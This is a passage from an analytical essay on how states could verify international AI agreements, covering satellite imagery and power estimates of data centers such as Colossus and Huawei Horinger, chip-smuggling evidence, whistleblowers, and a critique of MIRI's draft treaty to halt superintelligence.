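The Gulf states lost access to pictures of their own region while Iran was attacking it. Several governments have concluded that they need their own satellites. The United Arab Emirates had already started, and by June 2026 the Emirati company Space42 had five fully operational radar satellites. Pakistan launched five imaging satellites between January 2025 and April 2026. Saudi Arabia, which has very little in orbit, signed a defense pact with Pakistan and Turkey in August.

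Kelevitch doubts that this amounts to independence and thinks these countries have exchanged dependence on Washington for dependence on others. A Finnish company, Iceye, helped build the Emirati satellites, and China launched all of Pakistan's. Turkey's sharpest camera came from France and Italy, and Saudi Arabia would have to wait its turn to use it.

That is true of future satellites, but it understates what a country gains once one is working. The Emirates decide where their satellites point, and Washington cannot switch them off. Finland could refuse to help replace them, but the Emirates would have several years to find another partner. This is a much stronger position than Ukraine's in 2025, though it is open mainly to countries with money and partners in the space industry.

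### What is still hard to buy

Images are now more widely available than any other part of national technical means. A small state can buy better ones than the UN's experts in 1981 expected an international agency to provide. Some signals intelligence is also for sale, such as that of the American company HawkEye 360, which uses satellites to locate radio transmitters and can find a ship or a working radar that does not show up in images.

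States can also detect some missile launches by sound. According to Kubiak, the test ban network's infrasound stations can pick up the shock wave from a large Russian Proton rocket up to 6,300 kilometers away in good conditions, but can detect a short-range Scud from only about 130 kilometers. German researchers have used the network's data to catalog 1,001 space launches. The data arrive too late to warn of an attack, but they could help show whether a country was observing a limit on missile tests.

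Companies do not sell other governments' decrypted messages or access to informants inside their missile programs, and most states cannot collect telemetry either. This mattered in the last years of the INF Treaty. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty banned. A photograph of a launcher does not show how far its missile can fly, and no research institute published independent evidence. According to Kubiak, Washington took several years to share enough intelligence to convince its NATO allies. The Dutch government said it had confirmed the violation itself but did not explain how, and the public never saw the evidence.

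Access to old pictures is also unequal. In 1995 the United States declassified more than 800,000 images from its first spy satellites, but most of what it has collected since 1972 remains secret. Detailed commercial archives begin only in 1999 and have many gaps. An analyst who wants to know whether a building existed in 1985, or whether trucks usually visit a depot in winter, may find that only the United States or Russia has the necessary pictures.

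Trained analysts are scarce too, though software has begun to help. Researchers at the University of Missouri trained a program to find Chinese anti-aircraft missile sites in commercial satellite images. It cut the time people needed to search about 90,000 square kilometers from 60 hours to 42 minutes. The program worked because these sites have a distinctive layout and the researchers had examples to train it on. Researchers would not get such examples from a country hiding a new kind of facility.

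## Observing AI data centers from outside

The companies that sell satellite images of missile silos also sell images of data centers, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models. A state without its own satellites can therefore watch the largest AI projects being built, in Inner Mongolia as well as in Texas. Whether that would help it verify an agreement depends on what the agreement limits.

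### What an agreement might limit

Training an AI model takes a great deal of processing power, or compute, because the developer runs huge amounts of data through specialized chips and adjusts the model until it performs well. No treaty limits compute yet. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect that one might restrict data centers, training runs or both. It could cap the number of chips at each data center, or the number of arithmetic operations used to train one model, which was about 10^25 for the largest models of 2024. A more ambitious agreement might also ban certain research, such as work on more efficient training methods.

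Large numbers of chips are easier to observe than training runs or research, because they need a big building, a power supply and cooling. A training run happens out of sight inside the building. Unlike a missile silo, which had only one use, the same chips can serve customers one week and train a model the next. Daley points out that they may also do intelligence analysis or military work. Research on training methods needs some chips but depends mainly on people, and satellites can't show what those people are working on.

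Daley still considers large training runs sensible to monitor because they use so many chips and so much power that they can leave evidence before the model is finished. But the size of a training run will not always be a good measure of a model's capability. Developers keep finding ways to get better models from the same number of operations, and a model can also become more capable by doing more computation for each answer, without a new training run.

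### Ajman and Memphis from above

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a 2026 study from the Federation of American Scientists, tests how much an outsider can learn from ordinary commercial satellite images. Its author is a trained imagery analyst who had also worked on a data center database at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the growth of AI.

Analysts look for equipment around a large, flat-roofed hall. A substation looks like a gray lot with metal frames and transformers. Backup generators are plain boxes in neat rows, and cooling units have fans on top. A warehouse can have the same kind of roof, but it usually has trucks and loading docks around the edges instead. Most of these features are visible at a resolution of 50 centimeters, though seeing the small fans on some cooling units requires a resolution finer than 30 centimeters. Analysts then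 compare dated images with what companies, utilities and permit offices have published.

The first site was a data center that the company Khazna was building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. Khazna announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground. A free European satellite image from the day before shows the site's outline and disturbed earth inside it, so the announcement was accurate.

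Pictures gave less support to Khazna's next claim, on April 21, 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete. A picture from April 3 shows unfinished foundations. Later pictures show that the metal framing was only nearing completion in August, with bare foundation still visible at the eastern end. According to the study, the company may have meant something else by "steel structures." Khazna had also promised that the data center would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April it was giving December 2026 for the first phase. Data centers usually take 18 to 30 months to build, so an outsider with a few pictures could have doubted the original date.

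This was a fairly easy test because Khazna had disclosed the site's location and was exaggerating its progress, whereas a government breaking a treaty would want to understate what it had built. Still, a foreign observer could judge the building more accurately from the pictures than from the owner's press releases. American companies withheld many satellite images of the Gulf in 2026, but the images in this study came from European satellites.

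The second site was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The study identified three substations there. The local utility had labeled two of them on a satellite image in 2024, with capacities of 8 and 150 megawatts. The third was about the same size as the larger one, so the study inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts. The utility later confirmed plans to deliver another 150 megawatts, for a total of 300. The inference was accurate, but it relied on the utility's figure for the substation next door. In a country where utilities don't publish such figures, an analyst would have to compare the substation with ones of known capacity elsewhere.

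Aerial photographs also exposed a violation in Memphis. xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered plane in the spring of 2025 showed 35. After residents complained, the company began removing the extra turbines. It later received a permit for 15 permanent turbines, and a satellite picture from October 2025 shows 12. A limit on turbines is nearly ideal for this kind of monitoring, because they stand outdoors and anyone can count them. The residents could also take their evidence to an authority with power over xAI, which a foreign government could not have done.

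Finally, the study reports that Epoch AI used the site's cooling equipment to estimate its power at about 200 to 500 megawatts. The expected figure was 300. An estimate with this range can distinguish Colossus from a site ten times larger, but it is too imprecise to check a limit of 300 megawatts. Treaty monitors in 1979 had similar trouble detecting a 5 percent change in a missile's throw-weight with their instruments.

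### What the pictures miss

The study recommends satellite images mainly for sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts whose location is already known. Smaller data centers may occupy ordinary commercial buildings, and even a large one can be hard to find because its halls look generic. Construction is also easier to follow than operation, since there may be little to see except parked cars once a building is finished.

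Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study AI policy, argued in late 2024 that pictures were of limited use for tracking compute because they reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they draw. The Federation of American Scientists accepts that nobody can see chips through a roof, but says pictures are still valuable for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. The two positions are compatible because Heim and Pilz were asking about compute, which an agreement would probably limit, while the Federation mostly shows how well pictures measure other things.

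Thermal images could help show whether a finished site is running. SatVu, a British company, launched a satellite in March 2026 with a thermal resolution of 3.5 meters. One SatVu image, published with *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*, shows where heat escapes from a Bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas. But Bitcoin mining can use hundreds of megawatts without any AI chips, so heat alone does not show what the computers are doing.

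### Estimating power from fans

Newer estimates are more precise. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, updated in December 2026, explains how its researchers estimate a data center's power from pictures. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so the cooling capacity has to roughly match the power supply. The researchers studied the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found they could predict a unit's capacity from the number and size of its fans and the floor area it takes up. They multiply that capacity by the number of units and allow for the heat from lights and power equipment, which gives the power of the computing equipment alone. The whole site uses more, typically 1.2 times as much at a Google or Amazon data center and 1.4 times elsewhere.

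At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Their model gave a capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, converts to about 212 megawatts.

In principle, the real capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the predictions were 77 to 118 percent of it. But Epoch AI had used those figures to adjust the model, so errors at sites without such figures could well be larger. It once misidentified the type of cooling unit at a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

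By June 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimated the computing equipment in Memphis at 340 megawatts, drawing on company statements and official filings as well as pictures. The AI company Anthropic, which agreed in May to rent the whole site, reported more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips.

That deal passed one of the world's largest collections of AI chips from one developer to another, but the picture taken on June 15 showed no major changes since February except some solar panels next door. Outsiders knew about the deal because Anthropic announced it. If an agreement had set separate limits for each developer, satellites would not have shown whose limit the chips now counted against.

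Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a more encouraging example, a Huawei data center near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, China. Satellite cameras often record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning fan leaves colored streaks in the image. Epoch AI concluded from such streaks that one building was running by June 2025 and two more by August 2026. Water vapor above the cooling towers was another sign of operation. A patient analyst with sharp images can therefore sometimes tell that a data center is running, although the streaks do not show how heavily the chips are being used. Epoch AI also relied on Chinese publications, including a local government notice that another building was complete and a reported figure for how many of the racks were occupied. China could stop publishing such information at any time.

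The amount of compute a data center gets from its power depends heavily on the type of chip. Epoch AI expresses compute in "H100-equivalents," the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. It estimates that Horinger gets 81,000 of these from 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which covers a newer site in Tennessee, gives 1,112,000 from 946 megawatts, or 0.85 kilowatts for each. An analyst who assumed that Horinger had the newer American chips would overestimate its compute by a factor of about 2.5. In this case analysts could infer the chip type from the owner, since Huawei uses its own chips, but Heim and Pilz were right that they could not have done so from the picture alone.

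Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Epoch's database covered 86 sites in September 2026. By December the database included an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites are American, and these are easier to study because American companies advertise them and local governments put permits online.

### From 300 megawatts to 16 chips

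One draft treaty sets its monitoring threshold at 16 chips. A rough calculation shows that this is far too few for a satellite to notice.

Suppose that Colossus uses 300 megawatts in total and contains only H100s. Epoch AI estimated that the site's first 100,000 H100s needed 139 megawatts of computing power, which is 1.39 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the servers and networking. Suppose also that the whole site uses 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment. Then:

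chips = 300,000 kW ÷ (1.4 × 1.39 kW) ≈ 154,000

The original estimate of 200 to 500 megawatts would give about 103,000 to 257,000 chips. By the same arithmetic, 16 chips would need 16 × 1.39 × 1.4, or about 31 kilowatts, which is roughly one ten-thousandth of 300 megawatts.

The same assumptions can be used to calculate how long clusters of different sizes would need for one large training run. The example is Grok 4, a 2025 xAI model that took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. An H100 can do at most about 2 × 10^15 of the relevant operations a second, and the table is based on an assumed actual rate of 40 percent of that.

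| H100 chips | Power of the whole site | Time to train a model like Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 31 kilowatts | About 1,250 years |
| 5,000 | 10 megawatts | 4 years |
| 26,000 | 50 megawatts | 9 months |
| 154,000 | 300 megawatts | 7 weeks |

A cluster of 16 chips uses about as much electricity as 30 American homes. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a modern rack holds 72 chips, draws over 100 kilowatts and takes up about half a square meter of floor. Even without a roof over it, the rack would cover only five or six pixels in the sharpest optical images that most states can buy.

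Nobody could train a leading model on 16 chips, so a treaty with such a low threshold must be meant to address something else. One possible concern is research, because a small cluster is enough for many experiments. Another is that a training run can be split across several sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that a large run might be split across sites with around 5,000 chips each. They expect that a state breaking an agreement would avoid a single conspicuous data center, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small sites too. A site with 5,000 chips uses about 10 megawatts, well below the Federation's range.

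Satellites could help verify a freeze on large data centers. A state that broke the freeze by building a gigawatt site would need a year or two and a few thousand workers, and other states would probably notice long before it finished. Satellites could also show new halls at a site whose size was capped. They would be little help in detecting a small cluster in an office block, or a permitted data center that switched from answering customers' questions to training a banned model, so states would need other kinds of evidence for those cases.

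### A wider meaning of national technical means

Wasil and colleagues list five methods as national technical means: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. They apply the term to any method a state can use with little or no access to the country it suspects, which is broader than the usual meaning in arms control. China and Iran specifically objected to human intelligence when they signed the nuclear test ban.

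The difference would matter in a treaty. A government can promise not to blind a satellite, and may keep the promise because it has satellites too, but it is much less likely to promise to leave alone an employee who passes its secrets abroad. The wider meaning also makes NTM sound more evenly distributed than they are in the older sense, since Malaysia has customs records and banks but no fleet of spy satellites.

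The list omits signals intelligence, although the missile treaties depended on it. AI has no equivalent of telemetry, since a data center does not broadcast the progress of a training run by radio. The useful signals would be messages between engineers, managers and suppliers, or files taken from a company's network. The United States and China are among the few states that could collect these on a large scale, and America's closest intelligence partners would see some of the results. Showing an intercept as evidence could reveal how it was obtained, a problem Washington also faced with Soviet telemetry.

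Insiders could reveal what satellites cannot, including the purpose of a training run. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers and interviews would probably be effective for checking many kinds of claims. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving whistleblowers legal protection, secure channels and rewards. They draw on an American program that pays people 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that result from their reports of financial fraud. In one 2016 case, three informants shared $83 million.

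An insider can approach any government, so a small state has some chance of receiving this kind of evidence. But a large state can offer more money and better protection, and can check the insider's story against other intelligence. Such checks matter because one Iraqi engineer's invented story about mobile weapons factories helped to justify a war. Wasil and colleagues also propose regular interviews with employees, in case a state stops its people from making contact. These would be a good safeguard, but they would need the suspected state's consent, so another state could not conduct them alone.

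### Electricity and money

Electricity records could be a much better measure of a data center than its fans. If analysts know how much energy a site uses, they can roughly estimate how many operations its chips perform. Wasil and colleagues think this would probably reveal only large violations unless the measurements were very detailed. They compare the method to how economists have tested China's official growth figures against the country's energy use.

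Utilities and grid operators hold these records, and their governments can usually demand them. A foreign state would have to rely on what they publish or, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, obtain grid data by espionage. The Memphis utility published a good deal about Colossus. The United States is therefore easier to monitor this way than China, which may make American officials wary of agreeing to the method.

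A data center is also harder to detect from national electricity use in a country with a larger grid. Epoch AI calculates that a 3.3-gigawatt data center would use about 9 percent of Britain's electricity but only 0.25 percent of China's. A British grid operator would almost certainly notice such a site, but in China's totals it would be smaller than many ordinary fluctuations. National electricity figures would reveal least about large AI projects in the two countries that can most easily power them.

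Financial records are similarly weak at revealing small clusters. Epoch AI estimates that a data center costs about $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment. On the assumptions above, the 300-megawatt site would cost about $8 billion, and banks, lenders and investors would know about it. A cluster of 16 chips would cost around $850,000, an unremarkable purchase for a university or a medium-sized company.

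Wasil and colleagues suggest that banks could be required to report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they already report possible money laundering. One money-laundering report in the early 2010s helped American authorities uncover an international bribery scheme and seize more than $100 million. The United States has an advantage because so much international trade passes through dollars and American banks. Singapore and other financial centers would also have useful records, but neither they nor the United States would see much of a payment between two Chinese companies at a Chinese bank.

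### Who knows where the chips went

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers. They argue that large training runs may no longer need one large site, and that only a few companies make the chips and the equipment used to manufacture them. This seems right. The verifying state would start with a list of chips and trace each one, instead of searching the world for suspicious buildings.

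Much of the information for such a list is outside the United States and China. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that sits beside the chips, and Japan supplies essential materials and equipment. These companies know how much they sold and to whom, and their governments have export records. Neither Washington nor Beijing could easily get the same information from satellites.

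Outsiders can already use public trade statistics to spot unusual shipments of computer hardware. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier, a jump Heim had noticed. The jump helped investigators decide where to look for chips being smuggled onward to China in breach of American export controls, but it did not prove smuggling, since Malaysia was building many data centers of its own.

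Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a more suspicious mismatch in trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but two countries can also record the same shipment differently for innocent reasons, so an accusation would need further evidence. The comparison works only while both governments publish detailed figures.

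Private researchers can go further by combining sources. C4ADS (2026), an American group that investigates illicit trade, found a consistent pattern of chip movements in government records and trade data. It also examined Megaspeed, reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, which imported $4.6 billion worth from 2022 to 2025. C4ADS described the company's ownership as opaque, with possible ties to China. The group examined only six months of government records and thinks it almost certainly undercounted the diverted chips.

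The totals remain very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its median, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China. The gap between the high and low figures is almost five times the capacity of Colossus 1. A treaty that capped the number of chips in China would therefore start with a dispute over how many it already had. According to Epoch AI, much of the evidence came from American indictments and news reports, so the estimate partly reflects what prosecutors and journalists happened to find.

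Supplier records would also miss chips that China makes for itself, which are still a fairly small part of the world total. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. If Chinese production grows and needs fewer foreign parts, the records will become less useful. For now, they are probably the best available evidence outside either great power's control.

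### States that host other countries' chips

Customs records can trace a chip only to the building where it is installed. They do not show who uses it, and American rules generally allow Chinese customers to rent computers in other countries. The state where the data center is located may know more. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that governments may have legal powers to make data centers on their territory disclose data or change how they operate. An expensive data center is also hard to move, which gives the host state some leverage over the foreign company that owns it.

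Brookings treats this as a risk for the United States, but it could help verification. The Emirates or Malaysia could ask a data center for customer lists, power use and activity records without sending anyone to Washington or Beijing. Daley agrees that a real agreement between the United States and China would depend on cooperation from other states with chips and cloud services.

The United States already relies on such cooperation. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's trade minister told the Financial Times that the United States had asked Malaysia in March 2025 to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country. Malaysian officials could read the shipping documents, which contain information that American satellite photographs of the ports and new data centers would not show.

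A host country may not know what foreign customers are doing in its data centers, however. That same month, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, according to the Wall Street Journal. They planned to train AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models home. Fortune (2025) reported in June that the Malaysian government began checking the story after it appeared in the press. Malaysia had the legal authority to investigate, but it seems to have learned of the matter from an American newspaper. A host that wants to help verify a treaty would need to keep records of who rents large numbers of chips and have staff who can understand those records.

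A host government that has spent years attracting data centers may also be slow to accuse the company that built them, or the great power that licenses its chips. A precise public map of AI sites would help governments verify an agreement, but it would also help anyone planning an attack. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. Iranian state media said that one of them, in Bahrain, was a target because it supported American military and intelligence work.

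### What governments say they monitor

Governments have said little publicly about their monitoring of foreign AI. On October 4, 2026, President Trump created an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force," and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force is supposed to coordinate federal work to keep the United States ahead in AI, and will consult companies, consumers, religious organizations and others.

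None of these stated tasks involves watching foreign laboratories, chips or data centers. Clayton oversees agencies that could do so, and they probably watch China's largest AI sites. But the announcement is not evidence that they are collecting information to verify an agreement, or that they would share what they learn with other governments.

Even parts of the American government use open sources. Economists at the Federal Reserve (2026) relied on Epoch AI's data when they compared AI computing capacity across countries. They called the Chinese figures lower-bound estimates because so much of China's computing infrastructure is hidden from outsiders, and they left China out of their chart of planned expansion.

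## AI proposals that rely on American and Chinese intelligence

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, published a draft titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would leave much of the monitoring of AI to American and Chinese intelligence agencies. The researchers want to stop everyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until someone knows how to do it safely. They fear that such AI could otherwise wipe out humanity, and they think the halt might have to last decades. They accept that governments are not ready to sign such an agreement and offer the draft as a long-term goal.

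Parties would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that limit, and training Grok 4 took about 500 times the limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need approval in advance. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a declared building that inspectors could enter. The cutoff is 16 partly because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one.

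### Two countries on the council

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would decide by consensus, so either country could block any decision. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, such as keeping a register of chips. The Council would appoint the technical body's director and fund it, and each Council member could veto the technical body's decisions.

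Other countries that joined would have no vote. They could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The Council could also invite some of them to its debates and show them sensitive information.

The two founders would also have a say in other parties' ordinary AI work. Suppose an Indian company wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^22 operations. American and Chinese inspectors would come to the data center, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The company would have to show the technical body its training code and data, and the body would share information about the run with Washington and Beijing. ASML could not sell a chipmaking machine to a buyer in another member country without the Council's consent.

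Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, which oversees nuclear safeguards. The resemblance is slight, because the Board has 35 members and Russia and China could not stop it from reporting Syria to the UN Security Council.

### Article X and the flow of intelligence

The first clauses of Article X repeat the missile treaties' rules on the use of NTM, non-interference and concealment almost word for word.

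The draft's definition of NTM includes "cyber" capabilities as well as satellites, aircraft and signals intelligence. A government seems unlikely to promise not to interfere with foreign hackers in its networks. The non-interference clause protects only methods that respect international law, and governments disagree about whether hacking does. The ban on concealment also lacks the 1972 exception for existing practices, so it could cover the encryption that AI companies routinely use on their files. Washington and Moscow argued for years about encrypted telemetry, and this wording could start similar disputes.

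The draft deliberately does not require anyone to spy, on the view that governments already have enough reason to watch for superintelligence. Parties also would not generally have to share what they learned. A party that discovered an illegal training run would have to report it to the technical body, but would not have to hand over its evidence.

The technical body would have much stricter duties toward the founders, the United States and China. Each would run an independent verification effort built on its intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to give both of them "all information it receives or generates." No other party would have this right. After the UNSCOM spying scandal, by contrast, Blix had allowed intelligence to flow only from governments to inspectors.

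The rule could work badly even for the founders. If the United States told the technical body about a hidden Chinese data center, the body would have to pass the tip to China. Neither founder would want to give the body anything sensitive, so it might end up knowing less than either of them.

Whistleblowers would face a related danger. The technical body would have to protect their names, but it would still have to give Beijing the content of a Chinese engineer's report, and the details might be enough to identify the engineer. This looks like an oversight, which a later version could fix by letting the technical body withhold information from a country under suspicion. The draft would otherwise protect whistleblowers well, since parties would have to offer them asylum and companies could not enforce secrecy contracts against them.

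### An accusation against Brazil

Suppose that Brazil has joined the agreement. American intelligence intercepts a phone call suggesting that a Brazilian company has hidden 1,000 H100 chips in a warehouse near São Paulo. Scher and colleagues doubt that intelligence agencies could reliably locate a site this small on their own, so a lucky intercept is a plausible way to learn of it. The matter would be urgent. The authors assume that chips run at half their top speed in practice, so the time these would need to reach the legal limit is:

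10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.5) = 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days

The United States would first notify Brazil, the Council and the head of the technical body. Brazil would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. It could ask to see the evidence, but the draft would not require the United States to show it. The Council would have to provide "appropriate information in its possession," but it would decide what was appropriate, and the United States, not the Council, would have the recording.

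If Brazil's answer did not satisfy the United States, the United States could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. China would have to agree. This would give Brazil some protection, because Washington would need to persuade a rival, which might insist on hearing the recording. But China would vote according to its own interests, which might include a bargain with Washington over something else.

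If the Council approved the inspection, Brazil would have to open the warehouse within 24 hours, and foreign officials could search vehicles leaving it in the meantime. Brazil could reject individual inspectors. If the accusation were false, Brazil's best defense would be to open the warehouse without waiting for a vote. Opening the site would be harder if it were a naval base with secrets of its own. It would also help less against a charge of banned research, which might involve only a few people and ordinary computers.

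Even after a Chinese veto, the United States could act under Article XII, which lets any party take "Protective Actions" if there is "credible evidence" that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions include sabotage by hackers, seizure of chips and military strikes. The draft also presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so the United States would not have to show what the model was for.

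Except in an emergency, force is supposed to be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. But the government that wants to use force would decide whether its evidence was credible and whether there was an emergency. It would have to publish its purpose, its targets and its conditions for stopping, but not its evidence. Brazil would already have promised not to retaliate against a measured attack. The Council would review the attack afterward, and the United States could block any finding against itself.

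To leave the agreement, Brazil would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters. Other countries could still attack it later if they had credible evidence against it.

Scher and colleagues argue that states will use force against such a threat anyway, and that written rules make deterrence clearer and abuse less likely. The rules are better than none. But inspectors lost access after two of the precedents Scher and colleagues cite, the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the attacks on Iran in June 2025. They acknowledge that a precedent shows only that states can do something, not that it will work.

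### When Brazil suspects a founder

Suppose an American engineer tells a Brazilian diplomat that the United States is secretly training a banned model at a military base. Brazil would have the right to offer the engineer asylum and to receive an explanation from the United States within five days.

Brazil could also buy satellite pictures of the base. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, estimates from a single analysis that outside researchers can detect sites with about 10,000 H100-equivalents. By the arithmetic above, that many chips could pass the legal limit in about 28 hours. Pictures might therefore help Brazil show that a large data center exists, but not what its computers did over a weekend.

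Brazil could request a challenge inspection too, but the United States could vote to block it even if China supported it. The same rule would prevent either founder from forcing a surprise inspection on the other. They would rely on inspectors at each other's declared data centers and on their intelligence agencies for everything else. Brazil might also be able to send inspectors to declared sites, because the draft leaves much of that work to the parties in general, but Brazil would have little means of finding undeclared ones.

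Military bases would be the hardest places to check. Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that states may be unwilling to let anyone track the chips in their sensitive military data centers. The 2025 draft, which Barnett helped write, already allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites. This concession would probably help the United States and China most.

Article XII would formally give Brazil and the United States the same right to attack each other's data centers, but realistically Brazil could only publish its evidence or take it to China. China, the other founder of the agreement, might be able to confirm the evidence with its own satellites and agents, and it could threaten to leave the agreement. Brazil's evidence would then matter mainly because China had taken an interest in it.

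None of this would help if the founders agreed to loosen the rules. They could raise the training limits, approve exceptions for themselves or amend the agreement by consensus, without asking anyone else. The proposal describes the consensus rule as a protection against weakening the agreement, which is true as long as the two countries distrust each other.

### Why the authors chose this design

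An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was much more equal and would have created a central agency to do the monitoring. It appeared on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a worldwide ban on superintelligence.

| | Earlier draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 members, 5 of them the permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China at first |
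| Approval of a challenge inspection | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Votes for other parties | One each in a yearly conference | None |
| Interviews with AI researchers | By the agency | By the United States and China |
| Budget | Paid by all parties | Paid by Council members |

Under the earlier draft, if the agency decided that a declared training run was illegal, it would have had to give every party enough information to judge for itself. Brazil could have taken part in that judgment and obtained an inspection of the American base with eight votes.

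Scher and colleagues favor relying on American and Chinese intelligence partly because they believe both countries will insist on verification "founded on their own analysis," whatever an agency tells them. This is almost certainly right. The United States insisted on using its own intelligence in the test ban talks, and China has no more reason than the United States to trust an agency.

But the founders could do their own analysis without being the only countries to receive the agency's data or to vote. Great powers have accepted more equal rules in other treaties. Both founders signed the nuclear test ban, under which 30 of 51 council members could send inspectors to their territory. Both have ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modeled their challenge inspections. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote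 to stop it. The American Senate rejected the test ban, however, which is some reason for caution.

The paper also says that giving an agency a self-sufficient intelligence service would be unprecedented, and the French satellite proposal suggests that this is right too. The agency could still buy and study satellite images, as UNMOVIC and the IAEA did. A technical body with a few dozen image analysts and trade specialists could check some of what the founders told it and report to every party.

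A third argument is that AI develops quickly and fewer members can change the rules faster. But when the United States and China disagree, a council of two with mutual vetoes can do nothing, while a larger one could still vote.

Under the proposal, the Council can grow, though MIRI's *Summary* describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" consisting of the two founders. Each new member would gain a veto, which gives the founders a good reason to keep the Council small. Scher and colleagues expect countries with "specific leverage over AI development" might get seats. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have such leverage because of what they supply to chipmakers, and they would be wise to use it before signing. Taiwan has the most leverage but is in a weaker diplomatic position. Scher and colleagues suggest it could accept inspections without joining, as it does for its nuclear plants.

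The best defense of the draft is that, if superintelligence is as dangerous as the drafters believe, Brazil gains far more from an agreement that stops the two leading developers than it loses by being left off the Council. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that NPT members accepted expensive and intrusive inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. Two-power monitoring of missiles also made other countries safer.

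The missile treaties, however, placed no obligations on most other countries. This agreement would restrict their companies, put foreign inspectors in their data centers and expose them to attack if they were suspected of cheating. A government subject to these terms has a stronger claim to see the evidence than Norway had under SALT. It could accept the founders' special role and still reasonably ask for access to the technical body's data and for a right to see the evidence before anyone bombs its territory.

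### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another approach, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried aggressively to dominate AI would face the threat of rivals sabotaging its projects, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The name plays on mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because each could destroy the other in return.

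The threat depends on good intelligence. A state would have to discover a rival's project, judge how advanced it was and know where to damage it. Nuclear deterrence is simpler in this respect, because a government usually knows when a nuclear weapon has hit it. Analysts might wrongly see an AI project as threatening because they mistook a data center that serves customers for one that trains new models.

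Third countries would have even less protection under deterrence alone than under Article XII. The draft agreement at least contains numerical limits, milder steps before force and a review afterward, however weak. A state that relied only on deterrence could decide in secret that a rival had gone too far. If the rival rented computers in Malaysia, the state could sabotage them there, and Malaysia would have no right to see the evidence before or after. Other countries might still benefit if the threat made both powers more cautious. But few could make such a threat themselves, since most lack the intelligence and the means to carry it out.

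### Checking the computers instead

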